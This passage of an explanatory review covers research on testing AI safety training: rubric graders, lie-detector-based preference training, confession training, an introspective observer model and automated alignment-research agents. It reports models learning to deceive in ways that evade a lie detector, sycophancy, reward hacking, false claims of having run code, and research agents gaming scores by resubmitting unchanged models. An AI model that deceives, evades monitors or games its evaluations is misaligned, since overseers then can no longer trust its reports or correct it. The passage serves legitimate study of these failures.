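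Using a strong grader solved only part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare whole answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A perfect grader could not correct this, because the rubrics left out some of the qualities that mattered. Developers who use rubrics therefore need two outside tests, one that applies the same rubric more carefully and one that doesn't use it.

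Outside judges have biases too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses this by tracking scores from both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family throughout training, on questions unlike the training questions. If one judge is always half a point too generous, the size of the gap between their scores is misleading, but changes in the gap are still informative because a fixed bias cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The method is less reliable if the outside judge's bias depends on style, because training can change the style of the answers.

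These tests do not always find a problem. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls the training rubric's own score "by itself uninformative" and instead uses two rubric-free judges from different model families. Training with the rubric improved a separate measure of answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another, and both judges agreed on the direction. The gains are small, but they held for all three rubric weights tested.

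### Lie detectors in preference training

Gao and colleagues had to simulate the truth, but a lie about a document the model has just read is easier to verify. Cundy and Gleave (2025) therefore built a dataset of about 65,000 examples for *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Each example had background facts, a question, one truthful answer and one deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive only if the facts directly contradicted it.

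1. They gave 5% of the examples true labels and used them to train a probe as a lie detector.
2. A simulated labeller chose between the two answers in each remaining example. Its preferences followed a reward of 1 for the truth, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that the detector caught.
3. They trained models on these choices, using either DPO or GRPO.
4. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive.

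The rewards represent a hurried labeller who likes a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it. This labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave put the figure for a detected lie at about 5%, although their formula gives 12%.

The truth labels are GPT-4o's judgements, which were not used in training and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. If the errors were equally common for lies and truths, a perfectly honest model would appear to lie 9% of the time, so small differences near zero mean little. The main differences were much larger. The table shows three of the trained models on 100 prompts.

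| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate rose sharply, to over 85%, once the detector's catch rate fell below about 70% to 75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates. GRPO rewards answers the model generates, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference in deception to the model being freer to explore under GRPO.

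Models trained with GRPO became mostly deceptive even when the detector caught about two thirds of lies, although lying then earned less on average than telling the truth. If a detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. To decide whether a detector is safe to train on, developers therefore have to train a model and measure how often it lies, rather than rely on the average reward for lying.

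Making the detector stricter raised the share of lies it caught from about 68% to 91% and added few false alarms. It flagged 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, or nine more per 1,000. In a real product, lies may look less like the examples the detector was trained on, and the same increase in catch rate could add more false alarms.

The strength of the KL penalty also affected how often the model deceived. With a catch rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive. With a catch rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Cundy and Gleave's penalty, however, kept the model close to one that was already fairly honest, so it directly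 favoured honesty. They doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, because recent methods for training reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

The detector remained partly useful after training. Many of the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could still catch them, though it would also raise more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend training on a detector only if it catches over 90% of relevant lies. They also recommend that such training use a strong KL penalty and a method that explores little, and that additional monitors be kept out of training.

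The experiment measures the gain in honesty well, but its dataset has no score for helpfulness, so it can't show whether models became honest by becoming vague or less useful. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had already been through ordinary honesty training.

### Confessions and false confessions

Developers can train a model to report its own misbehaviour after it answers, instead of relying on a detector. They have to grade this confession separately from the answer, because a model that loses reward for each fault it admits will learn to admit fewer. Confession training can still affect the answers because both come from the same parameters, so developers should repeat the main task's tests afterwards.

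Researchers also need to check whether the confessions are true. They can plant a fault in a model and count how often the model admits it, but they also need a control model without the fault, because a model that confesses to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

*Did you lie?* (2026) shows that this control matters in practice. The researchers asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of four traits they hadn't been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed on seven or eight of the 40 (17.5% to 20%), while two Qwen models confessed on none or one. AuditBench's larger models started from the same Llama model, so some of their confessions may have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Some of the "false" confessions may also be accurate, because one trait was inventing citations, which ordinary language models sometimes do without special training.

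A false-confession rate of 20% would make confessions hard to use. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a fault and the model admits 80 of them. If it also confesses after 20% of its 900 sound answers, there are 180 false confessions and only 31% of all confessions are true. If the false-confession rate is 2.5% and the model still admits 80 faults, 78% of confessions are true.

### Introspective oversight

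While confession training produces one kind of report, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to answer any question about its own behaviour. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's parameters, but it refers to the assistant in the third person and is not rewarded for pleasing the user.

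In the first stage of training, the observer learned from examples to predict what the assistant would do and to explain what it had done. In the second, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the observer for predicting how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. They ran the assistant on the edited prompt to see what it did, then scored the prediction with the Brier score, which rewards calibration. They also trained the assistant to keep producing its original outputs, to limit changes in its behaviour.

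They tested the observer on five tasks that it had not trained on:

- **Sycophancy:** whether the assistant changed its moral judgement to agree with the user.
- **Lies under pressure:** whether a harmful context led the assistant to give an answer it would not otherwise give.
- **Reward hacking:** whether a proposed action cheated on a coding task.
- **False claims in chats:** whether the assistant claimed to be human or to have run code that it had not run.
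- **Value leakage:** whether irrelevant information about good or bad causes shifted a numerical estimate.

The truth labels mostly came from changing one thing and running the assistant again. For sycophancy, the assistant answered a neutral question 15 times, then answered five more times after the user stated the opposite view. The case counted as sycophantic if at least four of those five answers adopted the user's view. The observer saw only one conversation, which often contained no sign that the user's opinion had affected the answer.

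Across the five tasks, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907. A version of the assistant trained for general honesty scored 0.864, or 0.884 with an extra instruction to be honest. A larger outside model that read the conversations scored 0.828, a tool that translates internal activity into words scored 0.796, and asking the assistant scored 0.776. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored below 0.7, which suggests that sharing the assistant's parameters helped the observer.

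The observer's advantage was largest on sycophancy and value leakage, but it was slightly behind the best alternative on lies under pressure. The reward-hacking test had only 40 items, so an AUROC of 0.9 on it has a standard error of about 0.05. On a separate test of predicting features of the assistant's next response, the observer was right 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the tool that reads internal activity.

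The observer did worse when it reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning raised its mean AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, still well below the 0.907 it reached without reasoning. The researchers suspect the answer format, because they read the observer's exact probabilities for each answer when it didn't reason, but it had to state a single rounded percentage when it did. The outside model had the same change of format, yet scored almost the same in both settings, at 0.828 and 0.822. Reasoning may have helped the outside model enough to offset the cruder format, so the explanation could still be right. With reasoning, the observer had no real advantage over the outside model.

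### Whether other overseers still work

The researchers then generated new test conversations with the retrained assistant and reran the methods they had compared with the observer. Each method improved on average.

| Method | Mean AUROC, original assistant | Mean AUROC, retrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| Outside model reading conversations | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 0.892 |

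The paper offers three possible explanations for the improvement. The assistant's behaviour may have become more obvious, its ability to report on itself may have carried over from the observer role, or its internal activity may have become easier to interpret. The outside model improved least, which is some evidence against the first explanation. The test cases changed along with the assistant, so the new ones may also have been easier to classify.

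Some losses also don't show in the average. Most methods improved on sycophancy, lies under pressure and value leakage but got worse on reward hacking and false claims in chats. When the researchers trained the assistant role directly, without a separate observer, the tool that reads internal activity became much worse at recognising false claims of having run code (its AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.684), although its average over the five tasks rose. With a separate observer, the AUROC on that task was 0.854. Developers should check every untrained overseer on every kind of misbehaviour they rely on it to catch.

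The assistant may have become slightly less capable. Without reasoning, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.8% to 64.1%. If the researchers used all of the test's roughly 12,000 questions, that drop is larger than chance variation in the questions would explain. With reasoning, the score rose by 0.2 points. Scores on other tests were mixed, with some rising and some falling.

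These results do not show that the observer would be safe to use as a reward, because the researchers trained it to describe the assistant accurately and never penalised the assistant for what the observer reported. They recommend against using it as a reward because the assistant could learn to evade it.

### Chat tests, agentic tests and automated alignment research

Developers have to ask all three questions separately for each setting in which people will use the model. If they do safety training on conversations and then test the model on new ones, the test closely resembles the training. An AI agent that runs code and uses tools over many steps has different opportunities to misbehave, and good behaviour in a chat may not carry over. Developers should keep separate scores for single questions, longer conversations and agentic tasks.

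Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this progression. They had AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents could try a method, see its score and try again, so they had many chances to find something that improved only the score. Chen and colleagues used four sets of tests:

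| Test | Use |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks for each failure | The agents tried to raise this score |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced ability |
| One hidden safety benchmark for each failure | Helped choose which of the leading methods to test further |
| Petri, an automated auditor that questions models in invented scenarios | Final test, not used for selection |

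The agents were never shown any benchmark's test examples or told that the hidden benchmark existed. For all ten failures, the method with the best safety score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues made this comparison before using that benchmark to select anything. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri in conversations of one, three and five turns, and found less misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

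Using several benchmarks was important because when the agents optimised only one, the improvement did not generalise. Even several benchmarks did not guarantee a good result in longer conversations. In two further searches, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more novel methods. These matched or beat the earlier methods on the benchmarks, but in Petri's audits one did much better on power seeking and the other did worse on sycophancy.

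The check on ability was weaker than it looks, because a method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. This is not a non-inferiority test, and with 200 questions and an original score of 70%, a drop of 12 points could pass. Chen and colleagues also tested only three areas, and they acknowledge that the methods may have harmed other abilities.

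The study checked the agents' conduct as well as their results. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would improve its score, which is the same problem as choosing the luckiest of many training runs. The monitor may have missed other cases, so the true rate could be higher.

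In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time optimising Petri's score directly. The best version reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training. Because the search optimised Petri's score, Petri was no longer an independent measure as it was in the main experiment. The 65% is therefore much weaker evidence of better behaviour in general, and a fair test would need a different auditor.

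None of these experiments establishes how the trained models would behave as agents over long periods. Petri's conversations in the main experiment had at most five turns, and Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only during agentic work lasting days. They also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
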